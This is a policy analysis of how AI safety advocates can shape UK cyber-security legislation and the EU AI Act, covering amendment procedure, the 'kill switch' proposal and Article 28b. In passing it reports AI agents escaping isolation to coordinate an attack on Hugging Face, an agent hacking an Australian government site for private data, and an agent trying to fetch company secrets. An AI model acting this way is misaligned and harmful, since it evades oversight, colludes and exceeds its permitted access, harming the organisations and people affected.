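Parliament considers only amendments that are relevant to a bill's subject, or "in scope". In the Commons, clerks advise on this and the committee chair or the Speaker decides. In the Lords, clerks also advise but the House itself decides, and peers seldom overrule the clerks.

The cyber bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as power companies and hospitals, to protect their computer networks. It extends the rules to data centres and to firms that run other organisations' IT. A regulated company would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Ministers wanted to keep the bill narrow. According to Westminster Brief, the minister said when presenting it, "We regulate only where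 we must."

An advocate could use this bill to propose an amendment about AI systems that damage an essential network or run in a data centre, but not to license frontier developers or ban superintelligence. This approach works for hacking, but it works badly for some other dangers. A developer whose model can help design a pandemic virus, for instance, has not caused a cyber incident.

The choice of bill therefore matters. In March 2026, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on online safety, used the Crime and Policing Bill to seek new criminal offences for chatbot suppliers. Politicians call wide bills like this Christmas tree bills because they attract so many loosely related proposals.

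Spending rules also limit amendments. Only a minister can ask the Commons to authorise new public spending, so an amendment that sets up an expensive regulator can fail for that reason before anyone debates its merits.

### Getting a debate in the Commons

The first chance to amend a bill comes in committee, where only the committee's own members can move amendments and the chair chooses which ones they debate. A campaigner therefore needs a committee member who is willing to move an amendment for them. On 5 February 2026 the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer moved an amendment about AI to the cyber bill's rules on incident reports. It would have required companies to say whether an incident involved "failure modes not previously observed" in machine-learning systems, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

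Outsiders can try to influence the committee by sending written evidence, as PauseAI UK did. One submission published by UK Parliament came from a group "motivated by the severe risks of future AI systems". Both the submission and Spencer's amendment referred to "failure modes" in "autonomous and adaptive" systems. The amendment may have drawn on the submission, but both could have taken the language from elsewhere. Spencer's wording did not get into the bill. Twelve days later, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd repeated the government's line that existing rules already apply to AI, in answer to a question about cyber security law.

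The Speaker does not give reasons for selecting amendments at report stage, but generally avoids those that would repeat a debate from committee. Support from several parties also improves an amendment's chances. Sobel's amendment, NC12 (the twelfth proposed new clause), raised a subject the committee had not debated and had 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

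The Speaker selected it for debate on 16 June 2026. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs debated 19 proposed new clauses and 28 smaller amendments together. They discussed food supplies, Chinese components in cars, and the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. One of the smaller amendments would have required technical details of AI-related incidents to be sent to AISI within 72 hours.

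A proposal can be debated without being put to a vote. MPs voted on only three proposals that day. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one of them, on reducing dependence on foreign technology, lost by 77 votes to 255. The Commons gave the bill its third reading the same day, without NC12 in it.

### Sobel's shutdown power

ControlAI worked with Sobel on the amendment, which the press called a "kill switch". In an emergency, it would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running there. The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

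An emergency had to meet three conditions: the security or operation of an important network had been compromised; an AI system that a data centre had made available to many people in the UK, or to essential services, had caused or contributed to the problem; and there was a reasonable likelihood of a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to infrastructure or severe loss of life. Ministers would have had to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

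Data centre operators would also have had to install equipment for a quick shutdown, keep a secure line open to ministers and hold regular exercises. Failing to do so would have been a crime. These preparations were probably the most valuable part of the amendment. Another part of the bill already lets ministers direct regulated companies on national security grounds, but an order to shut down is of little use if the people who receive it have never practised.

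The amendment was weaker than its nickname suggests. It allowed ministers to make regulations creating the shutdown power but did not require them to. Their strongest duty was to publish a report every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. NC12 placed no duty on AI developers unless they ran a data centre themselves.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, as saying that the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligence on British soil. The amendment's text gives little support for that. A minister could not have used the emergency power against a model still in training, even if they knew about it, because the model would not yet be available to the public or to essential services.

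ControlAI also overstated its case in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* when it said that the amendment "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so. The amendment's list of definitions does not include superintelligence. The term appears only at the end, as an example of the systems that ministers would have to discuss in their six-monthly report. A mention in an Act would still have been a first step, because ministers would have had to tell Parliament what they thought of the danger.

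### Peers try again

The bill reached the Lords the day after it passed the Commons. At second reading on 14 July, peers complained that it had an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse (2026), in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Two days later, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a cyberattack, and OpenAI soon found that its own AI agents had carried it out during a test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

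The Lords examined the bill in detail from 1 September in Grand Committee, which meets outside the main chamber and takes no votes. A single peer can stop an amendment there by objecting, so peers normally withdraw their amendments after the minister replies. They use the debate to find out how firmly the government is opposed and to prepare for report stage, where they can vote.

Some amendments in committee aim only to get an explanation. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes one by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who described it as a "probing amendment". It would have stopped ministers from using regulations to weaken Parliament's checks on a code of practice. The amendment took up a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines the powers bills give to ministers. Advocates tend to overlook that committee, but it reports on almost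 every government bill and peers take its complaints seriously.

Lord Clement-Jones also brought the shutdown power back. Even some people who worried about national security raised objections. One objection, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026), was that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. A hospital that relied on an American AI system would lose the service whether the Americans withdrew it or a British minister switched it off.

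According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, proposed three amendments on legal powers for AISI and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for them. AISI exists because ministers want it to, and it has no right to see a company's model. An Act could have changed both. Another peer, Lord Birt, wanted a single regulator for cyber security, with power to recommend bringing more industries under the rules.

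Ministers refused all of this in September, though they were willing to enlarge the bill in other ways. Their own 64 amendments included new controls on suppliers that might threaten security. Peers therefore knew that ministers objected to these particular AI amendments rather than to adding to the bill in principle.

### The government's own clause

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech that the government would explore strengthening parts of the bill. He described a breach of Britain's cyber defences as "likely, if not inevitable". A week later the government tabled its own clause on AI incidents for report stage in the Lords, and peers added it to the bill.

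Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow. Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC, Miller writes that the government could gather information about an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He presents this mainly as a matter for businesses that use agents. Smith argues that the clause would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, inspect them and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

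Smith's reading depends on the bill's rules about "critical suppliers", the companies that essential services cannot easily do without. She argues that if an energy company used a foreign AI model, the model's developer could count as one. That is possible, but the rules would not necessarily cover every developer. A regulator would first have to decide that a particular developer was critical, which would be hard to do if no essential service used its models. The two accounts are compatible, because Miller describes the clause's likely everyday use and Smith describes the furthest it could reach.

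| | Sobel's NC12 | The government's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system contributes to a security or operational failure that risks a catastrophe | An incident in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent |
| Main power | Ministers can order a shutdown | The government can gather information; Smith adds inspections and compulsory tests |
| Target | Operators of data centres | Businesses that use AI agents, as Miller describes it; potentially developers abroad, as Smith does |
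| Duty on developers | None, unless they run a data centre | Depends on the regulations that follow |
| Duty on ministers | A report every six months | A promised consultation |

Advocates did not get the shutdown power, the emergency exercises or the regular reports on superintelligence, but what they did get may be more useful in ordinary years. NC12 would have applied only when disaster was imminent, and the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met its conditions even if the agents had been running in a British data centre. An attack like that fits the government's trigger much better. Ministers have also written into their own clause the idea that people might lose control of an AI system, which had previously appeared in a campaigner's briefing.

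Smith objects mainly to the procedure, which she says allowed too little scrutiny of the clause. The government introduced it at the last stage where Parliament could easily change it, after MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill and peers had finished theirs in committee. She expected a single day in the Lords, 26 October, to be the only real chance to examine it.

MPs did debate the clause on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes. The debate rather supported Smith's point. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and former engineer, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. By Miller's account, the minister said he might have to write to her. Someone would surely have asked him the same question in committee, and he would have had months to find an answer.

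Miller thinks the clause requires too little. He is the technology chief of HelmGuard, an AI security company, so he has an interest in persuading businesses to monitor their agents, but his example is a good one. HelmGuard's defences stopped one of its own agents when it tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. Because this caused no incident, the bill would let the company decide whether to report it. Spencer's February amendment would have covered prevented harm, at least if the company was regulated and the type of failure was new.

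Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar criticism of Narayan's speech before the clause appeared. She told ITPro that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and she feared that only the victims of an incident would have to report it. The clause did create a new regulatory power, but whether it resolves her other objections depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

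The bill is not yet law. Peers are due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. At this stage, the two Houses can discuss only the points on which they still disagree. Unless MPs altered the AI clause, it is too late to improve it, and a shutdown power will need another bill.

### Did campaigners bring about the clause?

Miller writes that the Hugging Face attack is "widely seen" as the reason for the AI clause. The dates partly support him. MPs had asked for AI amendments in February and June, and ministers had turned them down. After the attack, ministers proposed one themselves. The clause also covers an AI agent escaping its operator's control, as had just happened, rather than the emergency shutdown that ControlAI had asked for.

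But ministers knew about the attack throughout August, while they were drafting other amendments to the bill. They still refused the AI proposals in early September, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it. So the attack cannot have been enough to change their minds immediately.

Between that refusal and Narayan's speech, more incidents came to light. Narayan mentioned one in Australia, where an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website and obtained private data (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). A minister can more easily imagine an attack happening at home when the target is a friendly government than when it is a technology company. In the same period, Sobel introduced his bill and the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for legislation. Report stage in the Lords was also approaching. Peers could have voted there for a shutdown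 power or a statutory AISI, and the government did not have enough votes to be sure of stopping them.

Governments often avoid such a defeat by proposing a clause of their own, which gives hesitant peers a reason to let the stronger amendment drop. That would explain why the government introduced its clause just before report stage, but so would the ordinary timetable, since report stage was the last convenient moment for any new clause.

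The government's October package also limited foreign information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In June the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith had proposed an amendment to stop Britain from sharing such information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial, naming China in particular. The government's version would also exclude China. No dramatic incident explains this concession, so pressure from Parliament is the more likely cause.

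It seems that amendments to this bill could change ministers' position without a crisis when the request was narrow and easy to grant. On AI, the incidents were probably the main reason ministers acted. Campaigners and their allies had kept the subject attached to a suitable bill, so ministers had an obvious place for a clause when they decided they needed one. If the cyber bill had passed in the spring, as it might have, they would have had to start again with a new bill or do nothing.

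Narayan may also link the two explanations. In June he was a junior minister in the department responsible for the bill, and he wrote to MPs afterwards to answer their questions from the debate. So he had already heard the case for an AI amendment when he announced the change in October. His papers would show whether anyone in the department reread those amendments before drafting the clause.

### Winning votes in the Lords

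Defeating the government in the Lords is an achievement, but it often produces less than campaigners hope for.

Baroness Kidron won a House of Lords vote on a chatbot amendment in March 2026 by 203 to 148. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that the amendment would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it, or to supply one without assessing and reducing those risks. Kidron had new evidence from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which had found that eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help users plan violent attacks.

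The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, had two serious objections. People could have committed the offence without knowing or intending anything, and the law would have applied only to companies based in the UK, although the best-known chatbots are American. Peers also accepted his alternative, which would let ministers amend the Online Safety Act, the main British law on harmful online content, to deal with illegal material generated by AI. Ministers would consult first, and both Houses would have to approve the changes.

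Kidron answered that his amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". The same could be said of the clause on AI incidents seven months later. In each case the government responded to a demand for a specific rule by proposing a broad power for itself. Even after the vote, the offences Kidron proposed could become law only if the Commons accepted them, and ministers had already given MPs a replacement.

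The dispute over AI and copyright in 2025 shows what happens when peers keep insisting. During ping-pong on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the Lords voted four times to make AI companies disclose their use of copyrighted works, so that artists and publishers could claim payment:

| Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | 287 | 118 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 |

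The Commons removed the proposal each time. In May it relied on financial privilege, its right to refuse a Lords amendment that would cost public money. By convention, peers do not insist on an amendment that MPs have rejected on this ground, so Kidron, who led the campaign, had to rewrite hers. Each House usually sends back something slightly different during ping-pong anyway, because the whole bill can fall if both stick to exactly the same positions for long enough.

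Peers were in an unusually strong position because the bill began in the Lords. The Parliament Act, which lets the Commons override the Lords, does not apply to such bills, so peers could have refused to pass it. But few of them wanted to. One of the rebels, a composer, reminded colleagues that he and Kidron had said they did not wish to "collapse" the bill (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). Ministers could therefore wait for the peers to stop resisting.

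In the end the government agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI, and an assessment of the economic effects, within nine months. Elton John, Paul McCartney and most of the newspapers had backed the campaign. AI safety advocates have never had so much public help, and they should not expect four victories in the Lords to get them a better result.

### When ministers concede

Ministers were most willing to change a bill when they risked losing something they needed by refusing. In the welfare revolt of 2025, they risked losing a vote in the Commons. On the copyright amendments, they risked losing only time, because they could reverse every defeat, so they conceded little. A campaigner should therefore ask whether an amendment's supporters would delay or defeat the bill, because the government's whips will probably know if they would not.

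Ministers most readily accept amendments that give them a new power, because they can decide later whether to use it. They resist duties on themselves, and resist even more strongly any rule that might drive away a large investor. New clause 12 offered ministers a power but tied it to criminal penalties for data centre operators, at a time when the government wanted companies to build more data centres in Britain.

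| Concession | What it commits ministers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A letter after the debate | Explaining their position | Narayan's letter to MPs of July 2026, on food companies and connected devices |
| A report | Publishing their findings by a fixed date | Copyright and AI, 2025 |
| A power | Nothing, until they choose to use it | The change to the Online Safety Act that Lord Hanson proposed |
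| A limit on an existing power | Staying within it | Restrictions on sharing cyber information abroad, October 2026 |
| A duty on a public body | Letting the body act; a court can enforce the duty | A code to protect children's data, 2018 |

Kidron was responsible for the last of these too. During the passage of the Data Protection Act 2018, she persuaded the government to back an amendment requiring the data protection regulator to write a code for online services that children use. It helped that the regulator already existed, the subject was popular, and the amendment left the detail to experts. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI would be a duty on AISI to publish standards for testing models, which would be far easier to win than a new regulator or a shutdown power.

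Advocates have the least control over timing. The AI clause appeared three months after the Hugging Face attack, which was quick. A crisis that comes after a bill's last amending stage can't help anyone change that bill. The best preparation is to have a short, workable amendment ready for each suitable bill in the government's programme, and a peer willing to propose it.

It also helps to prepare a more modest version of the proposal. Supporters can argue for the full version in committee, then offer ministers the modest one before the vote at report stage. Ministers usually respond by proposing a power of their own, and the easiest improvement to request is then a deadline for using it. Several of the amendments that MPs debated in June would have made ministers act within six or twelve months of the bill becoming law. A similar deadline in the AI clause would have required the government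 to write its regulations by a known date.

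## Changing a text in the European Parliament

At Westminster, an outsider's wording usually gets into an Act because a minister adopts it. In the European Parliament, which has no ministers, the person to convince is the rapporteur.

The AI Act shows how much a rapporteur can change. The Commission's proposal had no duties for general-purpose models as such, but Parliament voted in June 2023 to make developers find and reduce the risks of these models before releasing them. Parliament called them foundation models, meaning models that are trained on broad data and that other companies can adapt to many tasks.

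### Who gets the proposal

Parliament's president decides which committee gets each proposal. The choice matters because a committee's usual work affects how its members see a law. Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) mostly deals with products, while Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) deals with policing and privacy. No committee has the job of considering loss of control over AI.

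Parliament first assigned the AI Act to IMCO, and an early briefing called *Artificial intelligence act* lists Brando Benifei as the only rapporteur. Other committees objected. Parliament took until December 2021, more than seven months after the Commission's proposal, to decide that IMCO and LIBE would lead together. Dragoș Tudorache then became LIBE's rapporteur alongside Benifei.

Disputes over which committee leads should now be shorter. A committee or political group has two weeks to challenge a referral (Mańko, 2024, *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*). It must justify the challenge in writing and propose an alternative, and the leaders of the political groups decide. An advocate who wants a particular committee to lead therefore needs the argument ready before the proposal arrives.

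Each political group has a coordinator in every committee. The coordinators share out the proposals, usually through a points system that lets bigger groups bid for more of them, and the winning group names one of its MEPs as rapporteur. Coordinators also mobilise their members for important votes, according to *From rapporteur to coordinator* (L24). A committee can appoint a rapporteur before the Commission has adopted a proposal, if the proposal is in its work programme (European Parliament, 2020). Advocates can seldom pick the rapporteur, but they can meet the likely candidates before the proposal is adopted, when fewer lobbyists are asking to see them.

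### The draft report and the amendments

The rapporteur's draft report is mostly a list of amendments to the Commission's text, with the original wording on the left and the new wording on the right. Some amendments have a short justification underneath. The draft report on the AI Act ran to 161 pages (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022, *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*).

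Early discussion of the draft was mostly about uses of AI. AlgorithmWatch's *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations* welcomed its new duties on organisations that use AI systems. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* describes a broad definition of AI and a longer list of high-risk uses. One addition, which the rapporteurs proposed seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was software that writes long texts readers could mistake for a person's work.

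When two rapporteurs from different political groups share responsibility for a proposal, their draft usually contains only what both can accept. Each can still propose other changes separately. Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 254 amendments by Benifei on top of the joint draft. So an advocate whose idea is left out of the draft can ask the same rapporteur to propose it separately a few weeks later.

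Any MEP can propose committee amendments if at least one member or substitute member of the committee signs them. The committee chair sets the deadline. For the AI Act, it was in June 2022, and MEPs submitted more than 3,000 amendments.

MEPs have only a few assistants each, so they often use wording from outside. A drafted amendment is more useful to them than a paper on the dangers of frontier AI, which an assistant can't submit. An amendment requiring developers to test their models needs a definition of the models, an article setting out the duty and a penalty for ignoring it. It also needs a justification that the MEP can defend within their own group. A conservative might support the testing duty because it spares small European firms from being held responsible for an American company's model, and a Green because it protects the public. Companies already supply wording on a large scale.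 According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed changes to the AI Act.

### Compromises behind closed doors

A committee can't sensibly vote on 3,000 amendments one by one, so the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs go through the text in private meetings and write compromise amendments, with staff doing much of the preparation. Each compromise replaces a batch of competing amendments, which normally fall if the committee adopts it. The rapporteur usually writes the first version, and a shadow who wants to change it has to persuade the others.

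After the amendment deadline, shadow rapporteurs need different information from advocates. They have to know which words they can give up without defeating the purpose of a duty, and which other political groups might vote for it. An advocate who has talked to several groups may know this better than any one shadow rapporteur.

After the deadline for amendments, MEPs can submit only compromise amendments or amendments that fix technical problems. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, almost six months after the deadline for the AI Act. By then, an ordinary MEP could no longer propose an article on foundation models, but the rapporteurs could still propose one to the shadow rapporteurs as a compromise, and they did so in March 2023.

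The committees adopted the result on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Advocates can gain little after that stage, because plenary can still amend the text but rarely undoes a compromise that most groups have accepted. In June 2023 the European People's Party, the largest group, proposed amendments that would have let police use live facial recognition in some cases, such as searches for missing children, but plenary rejected them.

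Mańko writes that since July 2024, a committee that gives only an opinion on a proposal can take amendments directly to the plenary after the lead committee has rejected them, and that its rapporteur must be invited to the shadow rapporteurs' meetings at first reading. These changes make a sympathetic opinion committee more useful to an advocate than it was during most of the AI Act negotiations.

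| Step | What to supply | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of committee | An argument based on the committees' official responsibilities | Two weeks after the referral |
| Choice of rapporteur | A short briefing for coordinators and likely candidates | When the coordinators assign the proposal |
| Draft report | Replacement wording, with evidence | When the draft goes to the translators, before publication |
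| Committee amendments | Finished amendments, a justification for each group, and an MEP to sign them | The chair's deadline |
| Compromises | Fallback wording, and news of who else would support it | When the shadows close that article, or at the latest the committee vote |
| Plenary | One clear amendment, a group to propose it, and votes from other groups | The plenary's amendment deadline, usually days before the vote |

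### The duties Parliament adopted in 2023

The plenary approved Parliament's position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Article 28b required developers of foundation models to do several things before release:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document those they could not remove;
- check the suitability of their training data;
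- achieve appropriate "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout the model's life;
- give other companies enough information to build on the model safely;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, also had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training.

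Researchers at Stanford University graded ten leading models against 12 of these duties that June, using what the developers had made public. No model met all 12, and the best scored 36 points out of 48.

### Which requests survived

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to the Commission's proposal by asking that it cover general-purpose AI. FLI argued that otherwise the burden would fall on smaller European companies, which could not see inside the models they were using. Its researchers published a definition of general-purpose AI in late 2022. In April 2023, after its letter calling for a pause, FLI published seven policy recommendations for governments in general.

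| What FLI asked for | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI within the law (2021) | No specific rules | A separate article on foundation models |
| A ban on more kinds of manipulation (2021) | Subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups | Also "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| A definition covering tasks for which a system "was not intentionally and specifically trained" (2022) | None | Almost the same phrase, with "designed" instead of "trained" |
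| A pause in training the most powerful systems (March 2023) | None | None |
| Compulsory outside audits of some AI systems (April 2023) | Outside checks for a few high-risk systems | Independent experts as one possible way to test foundation models |
| Regulation of access to computing power (April 2023) | None | A new EU body to record and monitor large training runs |

The definition is the best textual evidence that FLI's work reached the drafters. Its importance was limited, however, because FLI's phrase survived in a part of the law that had much less effect than the provisions on foundation models. Parliament attached most of the new duties to those models, which it defined separately in wording that resembles a 2021 definition by Stanford researchers.

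"Corrigibility" is another clue. The word is AI safety jargon for how readily people can correct a system or switch it off, and it was not common in EU product law. Someone who knew the safety literature, or had talked to people who did, evidently helped with the drafting, though the word does not identify who.

The Future Society had been working on EU AI policy since before the Commission proposed the Act. In September 2023 it published its best-known proposal for general-purpose models, which called for stricter duties for more capable ones. The proposal may have influenced the trilogues, but it cannot explain the position Parliament had adopted three months earlier.

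Other organisations wanted similar rules for different reasons. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group more concerned with corporate power than with extinction, published a brief with more than 50 signatories arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. They objected to developers using standard disclaimers to pass responsibility to their customers. Some of them had publicly criticised FLI's call for a pause only weeks earlier. Their support probably helped the rapporteurs, because MEPs on the left could back the duties without accepting FLI's view of the future.

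These documents show what each group wanted and when. Proving influence would require further evidence, such as a draft amendment sent to a rapporteur before the same words appeared in his text. There seems to be no public record of such a draft for Article 28b.

### What industry asked for

The largest developers wanted the duties to fall on companies that use general-purpose AI for risky purposes. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, describes lobbying by Google and Microsoft along these lines.

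OpenAI's requests are unusually well documented because *Time* magazine obtained papers from the Commission. In September 2022 the company objected to classifying AI-written text that could pass for human work as high-risk. Weatherbed reports in The Verge that some of OpenAI's suggested changes were later included in the legislation. The high-risk label for AI-written text had been removed by the time Parliament voted, but many others had also opposed it, and the rapporteurs had by then found a different way to regulate the same models.

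Pressure had less effect once the committees had voted. In late May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and the plenary kept Article 28b. About two weeks after the plenary vote, executives from 150 European companies signed an open letter claiming that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty" (Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*). By then, the letter could influence only the trilogues.

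Industry had better access than its critics. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 66 per cent of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, compared with 86 per cent for senior Commission officials. It used the same method for both institutions, so the gap is probably real. A public-interest group that cannot get meetings at the Commission has a better chance with MEPs.

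### Was it ChatGPT?

The obvious rival explanation for Article 28b is that ChatGPT made foundation models impossible to ignore. Within months of its release, every MEP had heard of it and many had used it. The rapporteurs circulated their first detailed duties in mid-March 2023, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4.

But the Council presidency had already drafted an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and some of the amendments that MEPs submitted in June 2022 also covered it. Parliament would very likely have adopted something on general-purpose AI anyway.

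The contents of Article 28b suggest that it had more than one cause. The rules on illegal content and copyright were probably a response to ChatGPT and the image generators of 2022, and FLI had not made copyright a priority. But Parliament also wanted models to be corrigible and a public body to keep track of large training runs, and those ideas came from people who were thinking about more powerful systems than ChatGPT.

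The committees had originally planned to vote in autumn 2022. Had they done so, Parliament would have fixed its position before ChatGPT was released, probably with weaker duties. The months they spent arguing over who should lead delayed the vote, and may have done more for AI safety than any letter. ChatGPT probably made the duties much stronger, while earlier advocacy had given the rapporteurs definitions and arguments to use when they needed them quickly.

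### What one rapporteur can and cannot do

A campaign with the signatures of 50 MEPs can put an amendment to a vote. A rapporteur can write the draft that other MEPs have to amend, offer shadow rapporteurs something in return for their support, and introduce a new subject after the deadline for other MEPs has passed. For an advocate with limited time, ten meetings with a rapporteur's office are therefore more useful than pledges from 50 MEPs, if the rapporteur is willing to listen.

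But Benifei and Tudorache needed votes from other groups, because their own two held only about a third of the seats. A rapporteur also does not control his own group. Tudorache was a Liberal, but the early briefing lists another Liberal, the German MEP Svenja Hahn, as shadow rapporteur in IMCO, so advocates who persuaded Tudorache still had reason to see Hahn.

Rival committees also limited the lead committees' control over the text. Axel Voss led the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion, and the Culture Committee wrote its own. Under a procedure that Parliament abolished in 2024, some of these committees could claim exclusive responsibility for particular provisions, and the lead committees had to accept their amendments to those provisions without a vote.

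Rapporteurs also leave Parliament. Of the two who led on the AI Act, Benifei stayed after the 2024 election but Tudorache did not. An advocate whose main ally had been Tudorache had to find another when the Act came back for revision.

### The omnibus in a different Parliament

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Its main purpose was to delay the rules on high-risk uses, most of which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The proposal barely changed the duties on frontier models, although it gave the AI Office more power over systems built on them. AI safety advocates therefore had more reason to defend the existing rules than to seek stronger ones.

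In 2023, the Social Democrats, Liberals, Greens and Left together held about half the seats. After the 2024 election they had 312 of 720. The European People's Party and the groups to its right had 375, enough to pass a text without votes from any other group.

The proposal went to IMCO and LIBE again, but the Social Democrats lost their rapporteur's post. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) names the new rapporteurs as Arba Kokalari, a Swede from the European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish Liberal who co-chaired Parliament's working group on enforcing the Act. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, their draft contained only the points they could agree on, and the shadow rapporteurs were expected to add more.

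The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk rules until some months after it decided that technical standards and guidance were ready. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026) reports that both rapporteurs, Kokalari and McNamara, objected, and Parliament chose fixed dates instead.

Lobbyists soon saw their own influence in the draft. The European Outdoor Group reported that FESI, a federation of sporting goods companies, had given both rapporteurs its position paper and proposed amendments. FESI did not get the single deadline it wanted for all high-risk systems, but it saw the fixed dates as reflecting its call for legal certainty. As with FLI and Article 28b, it is hard to tell whether the lobbying caused the change. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Council also proposed fixed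 dates, so the rapporteurs may well have reached the idea without FESI.

The amendments that followed divided along party lines. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* that centrists and conservatives wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI from the Act. Progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement and opposed most of the Commission's changes.

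The committees' joint report of 18 March 2026 gave each side something. It lightened the rules for AI built into products that other EU laws already cover. But it also restored a simplified registration requirement that the Commission had wanted to drop, and cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from the six months the Commission had proposed to three (European Parliamentary Research Service (2026)).

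Parliament also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. McNamara called it "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). The ban is the most encouraging precedent for an EU ban on superintelligence, because MEPs added it to a bill meant to lighten the law. But voters had just seen the harm in the scandal over sexualised deepfakes, and hardly any MEP wanted to defend the apps. Superintelligence, by contrast, does not exist yet, and large companies are trying to build it.

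On 26 March the plenary approved the negotiating mandate by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). That is 89 per cent of those who voted or abstained, compared with 80 per cent for the original Act in 2023. Four months earlier the right had used its majority to pass on its own a text on companies' sustainability duties, but it did not do so here. One likely reason is that the high-risk rules were due to start in August, and a long fight could have let them take effect before any delay was agreed. The Social Democrats and Greens also knew that Kokalari's group could form a majority without them if they refused to compromise.

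After choosing both rapporteurs, Parliament took about 18 months to reach a position on the AI Act but only nine weeks on the omnibus, which left outsiders little time. The shadow rapporteurs' amendments came out on 12 February, three weeks after the rapporteurs' appointment. An advocate who waited for the draft report before writing amendments would have had only a few days to find an MEP to sign them.

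## Influencing member states and the trilogues

Five months after the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, the French, German and Italian governments came close to removing them. National ministries had written the negotiating instructions, so an advocate who knew only MEPs could do little to change them.

### From national experts to ministers

Every member state has a permanent representation in Brussels, which works like an embassy to the EU. Its attachés sit in the Council's working parties, where they discuss proposals article by article, following instructions from their home ministries. The telecommunications working party handled the AI Act, but the Council gave the omnibus to a group it had set up for simplification laws. Advocates who knew the telecoms attachés therefore could not assume that these were still the right people to talk to.

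Governments can influence the text at this stage by sending written comments or circulating a non-paper, an unofficial document used to test an idea without formally committing anyone to it. An advocate who persuades one ministry can therefore get an argument to the other 26 governments.

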